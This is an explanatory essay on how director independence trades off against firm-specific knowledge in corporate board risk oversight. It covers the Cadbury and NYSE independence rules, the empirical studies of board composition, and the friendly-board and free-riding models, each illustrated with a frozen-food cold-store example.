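# Director independence versus firm-specific knowledge in board risk oversight

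## What do corporate boards do, and how did independence become the rule?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company on behalf of the shareholders, who elect its members. The directors choose the chief executive, set the company's aims, supervise its managers and report to shareholders on how the company is doing. Large companies need a board because their shareholders are usually too many and too scattered to control the managers themselves, since each owns so little that watching closely would cost more than it earned. The law requires companies to have boards, but Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) point out in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* that boards are older than the rules about them and generally much larger than the law demands, so companies presumably get something from them beyond compliance.

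An inside director is a board member who is also an executive or employee of the company. The chief executive usually has a seat, and the head of finance often does. An outside director (in Britain, a non-executive director) does not work for the company. Most outside directors have or had careers elsewhere, as executives, lawyers or academics, and they see the company mainly through meetings and papers management prepares. Some still have reasons to please management, for example because their law firm bills the company. An independent director is an outside director with no material business, family or past employment tie to the company. Stock exchanges define independence in their listing rules, the conditions a company must meet before its shares can trade there.

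In the United States and Britain, all these people sit together on one board. Germany has a two-tier system, in which a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board monitors it. In both systems, directors do much of the detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditors, the compensation committee sets the chief executive's pay, and the nominating committee looks for new directors. Some boards, especially at banks, add a risk committee.

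### Monitoring, advising and risk oversight

Boards have two different jobs. They monitor management, overruling or replacing it when needed, and they advise management, which is free to reject their advice.

Directors have not always put monitoring first. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) cites a 1992 survey in which 75% of directors said they set strategy, policy and overall direction. Only 45% described their job as overseeing top management, and 23% as being a watchdog for shareholders. Few of the directors were American, and boards probably became tougher after the survey, since dismissals of chief executives grew more common from the 1970s onward.

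Risk oversight is mostly monitoring. The board decides how much risk the company may take, checks that the controls for staying within that limit exist and work, and stops management when they do not. The British Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) listed risk management policies among the decisions a board should keep for itself. It also held every director, executive or not, responsible for seeing that controls were in place and working.

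Managers still handle risks day to day. Under the New York Stock Exchange's governance rules (NYSE 2003), the chief executive and senior managers assess and manage risk, and the audit committee discusses the policies that govern this work and the company's major financial exposures. The committee also meets separately with the internal auditors, who test the company's own controls.

Directors rarely detect trouble themselves. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect managers' wrongdoing directly. They think it depends on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the news media, and that it exerts its own influence by choosing the auditor and controlling accounting and reporting. Boards presumably have the same difficulty detecting a failing safety system.

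How much a director notices also depends on what they already know. General knowledge, such as how to read accounts, is useful at any company. Industry knowledge carries over between companies in the same trade. Firm-specific knowledge concerns one company's projects, people and risks, and nobody can learn it from general or industry experience.

Suppose a frozen-food company has a large cold store. An outside director with a background in finance will ask whether insurance covers spoiled stock. One who used to run another food company will ask whether the store has a temperature alarm, and management will truthfully answer that it does and that the alarm passed its last test. The head of operations, an inside director, knows that the night shift now switches the alarm off because it gives so many false alarms. No report mentions this, and an outsider would not think to ask. Economists call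 the difficulty outsiders have in learning such things the information cost.

The head of operations might not tell the board, because she works for the chief executive and the alarm is her responsibility. The chief executive may not volunteer the information either. This is one reason some economists see a case for a friendly board, which is deliberately less independent so that the chief executive will share information with it.

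### How independence became the rule

Early rules on independence were narrow. From 1978 the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, but it largely let the companies decide the makeup of the rest of the board.

Britain was early to set a standard for the whole board. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine financial reporting and accountability. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire kept the subject in the news during the committee's work. Its report of December 1992, known as the Cadbury Report, recommended that every listed company have at least three non-executive directors, two of them independent. Independent directors were those with no business or other relationship with the company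 that could materially interfere with their judgement, and the board itself decided who qualified. Companies did not have to follow the report's code, but the stock exchange would require them to state whether they did and explain any departures. This approach later became known as "comply or explain".

The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance recognized that independence had a drawback. It wrote that non-executives "lack the inside knowledge of the company" that executives have, and that their effectiveness depended largely on the information they received. It asked boards to review that information regularly, and chairmen to make sure it arrived in time and met its readers' needs. It also wanted executives to remain on boards for their "intimate knowledge of the business".

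Dahya and McConnell (2007), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, report that in a random sample of 460 listed British companies, the average share of outside directors rose from 35% in 1989–1992 to 46% in 1993–1996. Boards also grew from an average of 5.7 members to 7.3, so companies seem to have mostly added outsiders rather than removed insiders. At least 26 countries later published guidelines with a minimum level of outside directors.

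In the United States, the push for independent boards came from accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. Its main requirement for board membership was that every member of the audit committee be independent. The New York Stock Exchange and its rival Nasdaq, rather than Congress, required a majority of the whole board to be independent when they rewrote their listing standards at about the same time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, approved the New York rules on 4 November 2003, and most companies had until some point in 2004 to comply.

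The NYSE definition of independence is detailed. The board must find that a director has no material relationship with the company, and the director must also pass a set of fixed tests. A director fails if, within the past three years, he or she:

- worked for the company;
- received more than $100,000 in a year from it, apart from director's fees and pension;
- worked for its auditor, or was an executive at another company whose pay committee included one of its executives.

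Large business dealings between the company and the director's current employer also count against independence, as do many ties through close family. Owning a lot of the company's shares does not, because the exchange was concerned with independence from management. The compensation and nominating committees must also consist entirely of independent directors, and the outside directors must meet regularly without managers present. A company does not need an independent majority if one shareholder has more than half of the votes.

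All of these tests concern directors' ties, and the rules on knowledge are much less demanding. Audit committee members must understand financial statements, one of them must have accounting or similar expertise, and each company must publish guidelines that cover, among other things, the orientation of new directors. No rule requires an independent director to understand what the company makes or how it could go wrong. The exchange's 2003 statement that an independent majority would "increase the quality of board oversight" was a prediction, not a finding. As of 2026, the NYSE manual still contains the independence standards.

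Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, followed the boards of more than 8,000 US public companies from 1989 to 2005. Insiders held a majority on 21.6% of boards in 1989 and on 3.5% in 2005. These figures overstate how independent boards were, because the data count all non-employees as outsiders, including any with ties to the company.

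The rules sped up a change that was already under way. The average share of outsiders on boards rose from 60.7% to 66.3% in the twelve years to 2001, then rose another 7.3 points by 2004. Small companies had the most to change. Among those worth less than $75 million, insiders controlled 13.5% of boards in 2001 and 5.3% in 2005. The largest companies had little left to change. According to Spencer Stuart's *10 Years Later Sarbanes-Oxley Act Continues to Shape Board Governance*, independent directors already held 79% of board seats in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2002, and 84% ten years later.

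Linck and colleagues also found that after the reforms, boards had more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people currently running another company. None of those backgrounds gives a director knowledge of the particular company.

### Why simple comparisons of boards mislead

The obvious test of the exchange's prediction is whether companies with more outside directors do better. Researchers had been running this test since well before 2002, mostly using return on assets (ROA) and Tobin's Q, neither of which measures safety. ROA is a year's profit divided by the company's assets. Tobin's Q is the company's market value divided by the book or replacement value of its assets. If a company has assets of $100 million, earns $8 million in a year and has a market value of $150 million, its ROA is 8% and its Tobin's Q is 1.5. Researchers use Q because the extra $50 million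 should include the value that investors put on good governance, though it also includes brands, patents and hopes of growth.

The early studies found essentially no correlation between the ratio of insiders to outsiders and company performance on either measure. Hermalin and Weisbach reached the same conclusion in their survey of this work. One of the larger studies, by Bhagat and Black, covered 828 US companies and found no correlation with long-run share returns either. Boards with more outsiders did, however, make different decisions about acquisitions and executive pay, and they were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results.

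A missing correlation does not show that the mix of directors is unimportant. Hermalin and Weisbach set out the difficulty in three equations. Write *c* for a characteristic of the board, such as its share of outsiders, *a* for an action, such as dismissing the chief executive, and *p* for the company's performance:

- *a* = φ*c* + ε (the board's makeup affects what it does)
- *p* = β*a* + η (what it does affects performance)
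- later *c* = μ*p* + ξ (performance affects the board's future makeup)

Here φ, β and μ stand for the strength of each effect, and ε, η and ξ for everything else. Most studies skip the middle step and relate *p* directly to *c* to try to estimate the combined effect βφ. But if μ is not zero, the observed board is partly a result of earlier performance.

Companies tend to add outside directors after bad years. Suppose an extra outsider raises return on assets (ROA) by one percentage point, and companies appoint one only after their ROA has fallen from 9% to 6%. Someone who compares companies afterwards will see an ROA of 7% at those with the extra outsider and 9% at the rest, and may wrongly conclude that outsiders do harm.

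Companies also choose boards to suit their circumstances. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary firms. Each firm's performance rises with some board feature, such as size, up to a peak and then falls. Firm 1 performs best with a small board and Firm 2 with a large one, and Firm 2's peak is lower because its business is harder. Each firm already has its best board size. A line through the two firms' results slopes downward, so it seems that Firm 2 should shrink its board, but doing so would worsen its results. Similarly, if every company already had the mix of insiders and outsiders that suited it best, a comparison across companies could show no link between that mix and performance, however much the mix mattered to each company.

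An existing board is not necessarily the right one. In Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, a chief executive with an outstanding record gains the bargaining power to get a less independent board. Shareholders may not benefit each time this happens.

A better test needs an outside push for companies to change their boards, and the Cadbury Report comes close to providing one. Dahya and McConnell compared 509 British companies that increased their outside directors to three or more between 1989 and 1996 with companies that already had three and companies that never did. From the year before the change to two years after it, average return on assets at the 509 rose from 7.76% to 9.71%, while at their industry peers it rose only from 9.52% to 9.64%. Most of the gain came from tighter control of overheads. Share prices also rose slightly more when a company announced outsiders who brought it up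 to the three-director standard than when it announced new insiders.

This is the best early evidence that outside directors can raise profits, but the companies that changed started out behind their peers and then caught up, which could also have been an ordinary recovery. The code also allowed companies to explain instead of complying, so those that complied had chosen to. Dahya and McConnell declined to endorse mandatory minimums. The American rules of 2002 and 2003 were compulsory, and researchers later used them to test whether outsiders help more at companies that are easy to learn about.

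Directors from outside a company are freer to challenge its managers because they do not work for them. But they know less about the company and depend on its managers for much of what they learn.

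## Why might a chief executive tell an independent board less?

An outside director may know little about a company because the business is complicated, or because the chief executive has kept quiet about it. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, explain that she might keep quiet because the board that advises her can also overrule her. If she tells the directors what she knows, their advice improves, but they are also in a better position to interfere. An independent board interferes more readily, so she has more reason to keep things from it. Shareholders may then do better with a friendly board.

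Adams and Ferreira make this argument with a mathematical model of shareholder value. Evidence on whether real chief executives behave this way comes mainly from a survey of Swedish directors and from studies of how share prices react to mergers.

### How the model works

The model has one company, one chief executive and one board. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in a working paper of the same title, set out the order of events:

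1. Shareholders elect a board with a degree of independence *I*, from 0 to 1. Members of a less independent board find it more costly to challenge the chief executive, because some of their careers depend on her.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns something specific to the company that bears on it. With probability *c* only she knows this, and she decides whether to tell the board. With probability 1 − *c* the board knows it too.
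3. The board gathers information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. Monitoring here means trying to take over the decision.
4. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it prefers. If not, the chief executive picks, after hearing the board's advice.

The chief executive's interests differ from the shareholders' in two ways. She prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for them, and *g* measures the difference. She also enjoys private benefits of control, worth *b*, which she loses if the board makes the decision. Adams and Ferreira describe these benefits as the satisfaction of being in charge and her authority over subordinates, who may respect her less once they learn that the board chose the project. She likes advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves her in control.

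The board needs the chief executive's information both to advise her and to make decisions itself. Directors may know a great deal about the market, but they cannot say what the company should do until they know its circumstances. Without that knowledge the board would be guessing, so it leaves the decision to her. An informed board can pick the best project for shareholders itself, so it tries harder to take over the decision.

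A chief executive has reason to distrust an informed board's advice, even when the decision is hers. Suppose the frozen-food company wants to build a second cold store, and the right amount to spend is somewhere between nothing and $100 million. The chief executive has told the directors what the company can handle, and they can combine this with their knowledge of the market to work out the exact figure. She wants to spend $5 million more than that, whatever it is. If the directors told her the true figure, she would add $5 million, so they are tempted to give a lower one. She knows this and will not take an exact figure at face value.

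In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such a conversation can convey. Only rough statements are believable, and the further apart the two sides' preferences are, the rougher the statements must be. If $100 million counts as 1, then *g*, the gap between their preferences, is 0.05. The number of different messages, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*g* is less than 1. Three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so *N* is 3.

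In this case the directors can credibly say that the figure is low (up to about $53 million), medium ($53 million to $87 million) or high. The chief executive adds her $5 million to the middle of the range, so she spends about $32 million, $75 million or $98 million. The directors gain nothing by misleading her. If the right figure is $53.3 million, exactly on the first boundary, she spends $21.7 million too little if they say "low" and $21.7 million too much if they say "medium".

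Directors might want a reputation for candid advice. Adams and Ferreira think this would make them slant their advice less but not stop, because they slant it in the shareholders' interest and care more about being known for serving shareholders.

### When the chief executive tells the board

Without useful advice, the chief executive's average squared error in estimating the right figure is σM², which is 1/12, or 0.0833, when all figures between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With the board's advice, it falls to σε², which equals 1/(12*N*²) + *g*²(*N*² − 1)/3. Here that is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159. She typically misses by $29 million without advice and by $13 million with it.

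She tells the board what she knows if

σM² − σε² ≥ *I* σε² (*b* − σε²)

The left side is what she gains from better advice. On the right, *I*σε² is the chance that an informed board takes over the decision. It rises with the board's independence and with the size of the error that the board could avoid by deciding for itself. The term *b* − σε² is what a takeover costs her: she loses her private benefits, but no longer bears the error she would have made. Rearranging the condition gives the most independent board she is willing to inform:

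*I*′ = (σM² − σε²) / (σε²(*b* − σε²))

If *I*′ is at least 1, the chief executive informs any board. In the example, this holds when *b* is below about 4.25 (0.0674/0.0159 + 0.0159).

Now suppose she values control twice as much, with *b* at 8.5. With a fully independent board, she would lose 0.0159 × 8.484, or 0.135, by talking and still gain only 0.067 from better advice, so she keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the loss halves to about 0.067, and she is just willing to talk. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.0674/0.135 is about 0.50.

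The model's scale for the cost of monitoring is arbitrary, so a *b* of 8.5 has no meaning outside the model. The example shows how the quantities move together, but not how many real chief executives are in this position.

### Which board shareholders should choose

If the chief executive does not value control very highly, shareholders can elect a fully independent board and she will still tell it what she knows, so the board both advises and monitors well. In the example, this happens whenever *b* is below 4.25.

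When the chief executive values control more, shareholders cannot have a board that is both fully independent and informed by her. They can elect a friendly board with independence *I*′, the highest level at which she will still inform it. Going lower would not help them, because an informed board is more useful to shareholders the more willing it is to act. Or they can elect a fully independent board, which she will tell nothing, and rely on it to find out for itself.

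A fully independent board is the better choice only if *c* is low, meaning that the board often learns the company's circumstances on its own. In the example with *b* at 8.5, shareholders prefer the friendly board unless *c* is below about 0.0025, which means the independent board fails to learn those circumstances in fewer than about one decision in 400. The threshold is this low because monitoring adds so little in the example. Even a fully independent and fully informed board takes over fewer than one decision in fifty, while advice improves nearly all the others.

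Adams and Ferreira's Lemma 1 generalizes this result. Whenever a fully independent board would hear nothing from the chief executive, a friendly board is better for shareholders if *c* is high enough. When *c* is 1, an independent board learns nothing, so it can neither advise nor monitor, whereas a friendly board does some of both.

In the basic model, directors want exactly what shareholders want, and friendly directors only find it harder to challenge the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira also consider directors whose preferences differ from the shareholders'. They show in Propositions 9 and 10 that advice gets noisier as the preferences of the board and the chief executive differ more. Directors who share some of her taste for larger projects can give her more precise advice, which is another reason shareholders might want a friendly board.

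Applying the formulas to the cold store, with *b* still at 8.5, shows how much this matters:

| Gap between preferred projects (*g*) | Number of messages (*N*) | Error left after advice (σε²) | Most independent board she informs (*I*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | any board |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0 |

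A chief executive has less reason to inform the board when the gap between what she and the directors want to spend is wider. Their advice is worth less to her, and an informed board has more to gain by taking over the decision. When she wants to spend $25 million more than the directors do, she can't believe anything they say, and she gains nothing by informing even the friendliest board.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules demanding more independence, such as those the New York Stock Exchange had recently adopted, can hurt shareholders of companies with a single board. They do not expect the same harm under a two-tier board, where different people do the advising and the monitoring.

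In the sole-board model, the chief executive does not choose which directors to confide in. The board acts as one body with one level of independence, and she informs either the whole board or none of it. People often shorten the theory to the claim that chief executives will not confide in independent directors. Schmidt (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions*, writes that the chief executive "is not willing to share inside information with independent directors". In the model, adding two friendly advisers to a tough board would make her more willing to share information only by making the board as a whole less likely to overrule her. A real chief executive can confide in a friend on the board, but the model does not cover what the friend would then tell the other directors.

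### How far the assumptions hold

Adams and Ferreira argue that directors cannot simply demand information and punish a chief executive who withholds it, because they spend little time at the company and may not know what to ask for. Sometimes the chief executive has nothing to report, and a board that cannot tell this apart from concealment would end up punishing honest silence. In the model, she can withhold information but cannot lie. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2003), explains that this is because the board can check her information afterwards, for example through reports.

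*What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study of board minutes, found that boards requested further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed. Management presented only one option on 99% of the issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. The study covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The minutes cannot show whether directors rarely asked for more because they already had what they needed or because they did not know what was missing.

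The assumption is probably too strong for matters that a board can specify in advance. For example, a board can require a monthly list of failed alarm tests, which the head of internal audit can deliver without going through the chief executive. In the model, such a report lowers *c*, and a low *c* favours an independent board.

The chief executive is the board's main source of information and may be able to raise *c*, which the model treats as a fixed feature of the company. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, show that she may entrench herself by choosing complex projects, which widen her information advantage. Shareholders may respond by committing to a board made up mostly of advisers. If so, she gets a more agreeable board by making the company harder to understand.

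Adams and Ferreira also assume that the information already exists and that the chief executive only decides whether to pass it on. *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) studies a chief executive who decides what to find out, for instance by choosing the team that investigates a takeover target. It assumes she can do this when a project involves a new technology or market, which may fit a company developing AI better than Adams and Ferreira's assumption does. Its conclusion about friendly boards is close to the opposite of Adams and Ferreira's.

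Suppose a new project could be worth anything from minus $10 million to plus $10 million to shareholders, with every value equally likely. The chief executive likes to expand and wants any project that loses less than $6 million. She designs a test, chooses the pass mark, and tells the board only whether the project passed. If she sets the mark at minus $6 million, the average project that passes is worth $2 million. A board with the same aims as the shareholders will approve a project that passes, and so will a board that requires a minimum expected gain of $2 million or less.

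A much more cautious board, one that insists on an expected gain of $5 million, forces the chief executive to raise the pass mark to zero, so every project that passes is worth having. But the same board will also turn down a familiar project known to be worth $3 million. Gregor and Michaeli conclude that the best board in their model is never one that shares the chief executive's enthusiasm. It is either neutral or very cautious, depending on how often the company meets novel projects and how strongly she wants to expand.

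The two models' predictions differ because the models give the chief executive different choices. A tough board may lead her to withhold facts that she already has and the board cannot get any other way, but it may lead her to commission better evidence when she needs that evidence to win approval. Much of risk oversight probably involves both situations. For example, a night shift's habit of switching off an alarm is a fact that already exists, whereas managers design the safety tests for a new refrigerant.

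*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarizes a model in which shareholders want a slightly friendly board if the chief executive is well informed, because talking to her is then the best way for the board to learn. If she is not, they want a slightly antagonistic board, which will look for information itself.

Adams and Ferreira assume that friendlier boards monitor less, though they acknowledge that insiders might be better monitors because they understand the business. They make this assumption partly because the best board would otherwise consist entirely of insiders, the opposite of what most governance advocates recommend. They also assume that shareholders choose the board, while admitting that in practice shareholders may have little control over it.

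Which board is best for shareholders can also depend on the board's powers. Chakraborty and Yılmaz (2017), in *Authority, Consensus, and Governance*, agree that boards aligned with management exchange precise information with it. But they find that such boards may not be best for shareholders when the conflict of interest is serious, and that if the board can veto management's proposals, the best board for shareholders is more closely aligned with them.

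What exactly the chief executive fears seems to matter less. In Adams and Ferreira's 2003 draft, she fears dismissal. She does not know how able she is and her job is safe for now, so anything that helps the board judge her can only put her job at risk. She faces the same choice between getting better advice and keeping the board less informed about her, and a friendly board can again be best.

In the model, only shareholder value counts, and this assumption matters most for safety. Suppose a project is profitable but could injure people outside the company. Shareholders may bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost sales, but the model leaves out the rest. The people at risk may care less about the quality of the board's advice than about how often a board that understands the danger steps in.

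People who need the board to step in would not always want the more independent board. In the cold store example with *b* at 8.5, the friendly board always has the information but is half as likely to act on it as an informed independent board. The independent board has the information only when it finds out for itself. Someone who cared only about informed intervention would therefore choose the friendly board when *c* is above one half and the independent board when it is below. Shareholders do better with the friendly board whenever *c* is above 0.0025, so when *c* is between 0.0025 and one half, the friendly board is better for them and worse for anyone who needs the board to step in.

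Directors themselves may also care about outsiders, and Adams and Ferreira note that some American states allow them to consider other interests. If the chief executive does not share this concern, her preferences differ more from the board's, and she has more reason to tell the board less.

### What directors report

Researchers can rarely observe what a chief executive tells the board, so Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed all resident directors, chief executives and deputy chief executives of Sweden's 286 listed companies. She mailed questionnaires to their homes in 2006, and the national statistics agency collected the replies and removed the names. Replies came from 502 of the 1,372 directors (36.6%) and 126 of the 424 executives (29.7%). Swedish boards can include at most one senior manager, so nearly all the directors were outsiders, though many had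 ties to a large shareholder.

The directors thought of a recent strategic decision and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They mostly felt well informed, with an average score of 4.8 for the statement that management had given them enough information. The statement that the chief executive often asked for their advice averaged 4.0, and the statement that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy averaged 2.5.

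Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. Each extra point on the advice question was associated with about 24% higher odds of a higher information score, after Adams controlled for the director's experience, the industry, and the size of the board and the company. This fits the idea that chief executives share information to get advice.

The theory also implies that directors who act as monitors receive less information, but the evidence for this is weaker. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors rated their information slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap was clearer only among directors who worked in the company's own industry, and even there it was only marginally significant. Monitors did speak up less in discussions and felt that management valued their contributions less.

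For each extra point of agreement with the statement "I am friends with the CEO", directors' odds of a higher advice score were about 50% higher, and friendship made no difference to how much they saw themselves as monitors. Adams suggests that personal ties may help a board win the chief executive's trust. But her analysis of information does not include friendship, so the survey does not directly show that chief executives tell their friends more.

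The executives' answers broadly agreed with the directors'. Executives who often asked for advice valued the directors' input more, and those who thought the board mainly evaluated management valued it less. Adams did not ask them whether they gave the board enough information, because she doubted that they would admit to giving too little.

Directors cannot report what they have never heard about, so the outside directors of the frozen-food company would probably have rated their information about the alarm highly. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether advising makes directors feel informed or chief executives consult the directors who already know most. Adams checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents, and correcting for this left her main results unchanged. On balance, the survey is fair evidence that directors who advise also tend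 to feel informed, but weak evidence that independence makes chief executives secretive.

### What mergers show

Schmidt's thesis tested the theory on 7,154 mergers between 1994 and 2006. He treated a board as friendly if the chief executive had a social connection to one of its members, such as belonging to the same club or charity, or earning MBAs from the same school within a year of each other. He measured success by how the buyer's share price moved around the announcement. He also scored each buyer on how much it seemed to need advice, for example because it was complex or had an inexperienced chief executive, and on how much it needed monitoring, for example because it had spare cash and an entrenched chief executive.

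Buyers with social ties gained 0.15% on average, against 0.81% for the others. Ties lowered the return by 1.38 percentage points among companies that scored above the middle on the need for monitoring, but raised it by 1.91 points among those above the middle on the need for advice. The published version, Schmidt (2015), reports the same pattern.

The mergers with the largest gains and losses fit the same pattern. In the mergers from 1998 to 2001 that cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion, 64% of the chief executives had a tie to the board, compared with 31% in all mergers of those years. Most of these connected buyers had a high need for monitoring. Ties were also common, at close to 58%, in the mergers that gained shareholders more than $1 billion, but most of those connected buyers had a high need for advice.

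Schmidt found that directors' social ties to the chief executive had little relation to the share of outside directors on the board, and that this share had no consistent effect on returns. A director can pass the stock exchange's tests of independence and still be the chief executive's friend, so a rule that adds independent directors does not necessarily make a board less friendly in the model's sense.

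Later studies that also use social ties have found benefits. *Friendly Boards and Innovation* links friendly boards to more patents and more citations of those patents, especially at companies that need more advice. *The Effects of CEO-Board Interpersonal Networks on Cross-Border Merger Outcomes*, which covers 34 countries, reports that investors reacted well to cross-border mergers by companies with friendly boards, again especially where the need for advice was high.

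None of the merger and patent studies measures what chief executives tell their boards. Friends on the board might also help because they share the chief executive's outlook or are good directors, although Schmidt's results grew stronger when he allowed for company characteristics that might explain the ties. Fracassi and Tate, in *External Networking*, note that a powerful chief executive may appoint people she knows because she can judge their quality, or because she wants weaker monitoring. The losses Schmidt found at companies with a high need for monitoring are what one would expect if some chief executives appoint friends to weaken monitoring.

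## What does theory say when outside directors must pay to learn about the firm?

Outside directors could stay ignorant even if the chief executive hid nothing, because it takes work to apply general expertise to a particular company. A finance professor on the board may understand investment decisions better than the managers, but still has to study the company's projects before that understanding is useful. Each director may also hope that another director will do this work.

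Harris and Raviv's *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005) models a company choosing the scale of its business, where the best scale is *a* + *p*. Insiders learn *a* through their jobs, without extra effort. Outsiders can learn *p*, which might depend on the market, but only by making an effort. Insiders prefer a scale of *a* + *p* + *b*, where *b* is their bias towards a bigger company. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best scale.

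Neither insiders nor outsiders can look up the other side's figure. Each side can pass on only rough statements, for the same reason that the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model will not take the board's exact figure at face value. Studying therefore never gives outsiders the insiders' information. Through study, an outside director at the frozen-food company could work out how fast demand will grow, but not that the night shift switches off the alarm.

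### Why directors leave the work to each other

Outsiders in the model share whatever they learn, so the board needs only one of them to succeed. This tempts each of them to free-ride, that is, to leave the work to the others. With *n* outsiders, each makes an effort *e*, which is also the chance of learning *p*, up to the point where

*c*′(*e*) = (1 − *e*)^(*n* − 1) × α*V*

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, *V* is what the information is worth to the company, α is the director's share of the company, and (1 − *e*)^(*n* − 1) is the chance that all the other outsiders fail, which is the only case in which the director's effort makes a difference.

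Here is a made-up example. An informed board would save the frozen-food company $8 million on its second cold store, and each outside director owns 0.125% of the shares, so each gains $10,000 if anyone on the board learns enough. Studying costs a director $2,000 worth of time and succeeds half the time. A lone director expects to gain $5,000 and studies. A second director adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, worth $2,500, and also studies. A third would add only 12.5 points, worth $1,250, which is less than the cost. If three or more directors cannot agree on who should do the work, each will study only some of the time:

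| Outside directors | Chance that each one studies | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 19% | 64% |

In this example, a board with ten outsiders is less likely to be informed than a board with two. More generally, Harris and Raviv say that adding outsiders brings more "heads" but less informed ones, and the best number of outsiders balances the two effects. When learning gets harder, both that number and profits fall.

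This result depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises as each member does more. Adams and colleagues use a simple example to show that, depending on this steepness, a larger team can do more or less work in total. The model also leaves out boards' ability to give a job to a named committee, although the other directors may still find it hard to tell how thoroughly the committee did it.

### When insiders should control the board

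In Harris and Raviv's model, the side that controls the board can make the decision itself or hand it to the other side. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the right amount to spend on the cold store is the sum of two figures. The first depends on the company's own operations and lies between zero and $100 million, and only insiders know it. The second depends on the market and lies between zero and $30 million, and outsiders can learn it. Insiders want to spend $5 million more than the right amount.

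Uninformed outsiders who control the board should let the insiders decide. The insiders will spend an extra $5 million, but their knowledge of the larger figure is worth more than that. Harris and Raviv show that uninformed outsiders will hand over the decision whenever this extra spending, *b*, is smaller than the standard deviation of the insiders' figure, which is $29 million here. Since nobody knows the market figure, the amount spent typically misses the right one by $10 million.

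Studying does not help these outsiders, whose typical miss is still $10 million. Insiders know that informed outsiders prefer to hand over the decision when the market figure is high, so insiders treat a handover as a sign of strong demand and spend accordingly. If the figure is below about $15 million, a handover would lead to heavy overspending, and the outsiders do better to decide for themselves with only a rough idea of the larger figure.

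Insiders who control the board learn nothing about the market from the fact that they are deciding. Outsiders who have studied can credibly tell them whether the market figure is above or below $25 million, and the typical miss falls to $8.2 million. Shareholders are better off, even though the insiders still overspend by $5 million, so the outsiders, who own shares, now have a reason to study.

The answer changes if the outsiders can learn the more important figure. If the two ranges are swapped and the outsiders have studied, the typical miss is $6.6 million when they control the board and $10 million when the insiders do.

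More generally, Harris and Raviv show in their model that shareholders prefer insider control when insiders' information is much more important than what outsiders can learn. Shareholders prefer outsider control when the two sides' information is about equally important, or when insiders' bias is large relative to the importance of what they know. Harris and Raviv expect high-tech startups to have insider-controlled boards with few outsiders.

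They also apply the model to audit committees, assuming that outsiders know only part of what insiders know about the company's earnings. Outsiders would then rather accept a slightly inflated earnings figure than guess at the true one, so who controls the committee doesn't affect the accuracy of the accounts. A real audit committee can also have an auditor check the figure, so the result is mostly a warning about committees that have no means of checking for themselves.

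### Insiders who want the top job

Outsiders may be able to get insiders' information from someone other than the chief executive. In *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005), the other inside directors know how good the company's projects are, and some hope to become the next chief executive. The outsiders help choose the successor, so an insider who tells them that a project is bad improves her chances of promotion.

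Adding insiders to the board increases competition for the top job and gives insiders more reason to speak up, but it also gives them more influence over which projects go ahead. Adding outsiders makes it easier to reject bad projects, but outsiders find it harder to coordinate as their number grows. The best board balances these effects. Outsiders' power gives insiders a reason to speak up, a benefit it does not have in Harris and Raviv's model.

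Suppose the chief executive of the frozen-food company wants the second cold store mainly because she likes running a bigger company. The head of operations and the head of sales both hope to succeed her, and either might tell the outside directors that the existing store is half empty. The head of operations would still have no reason to mention the alarm, because it was her own failure. Competing for the job would probably make her more careful to hide it, though the head of sales might bring it up if he knew.

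Adams and colleagues doubt that subordinates often take concerns about a chief executive to outside directors. Subordinates rarely defy a chief executive, and those who report wrongdoing tend to suffer for it. At Enron, Sherron Watkins took her concerns about the accounts to the chief executive, Ken Lay, rather than to the outside directors. However, private conversations with directors would leave little trace, and a chief executive who feared them might behave well enough to make them unnecessary.

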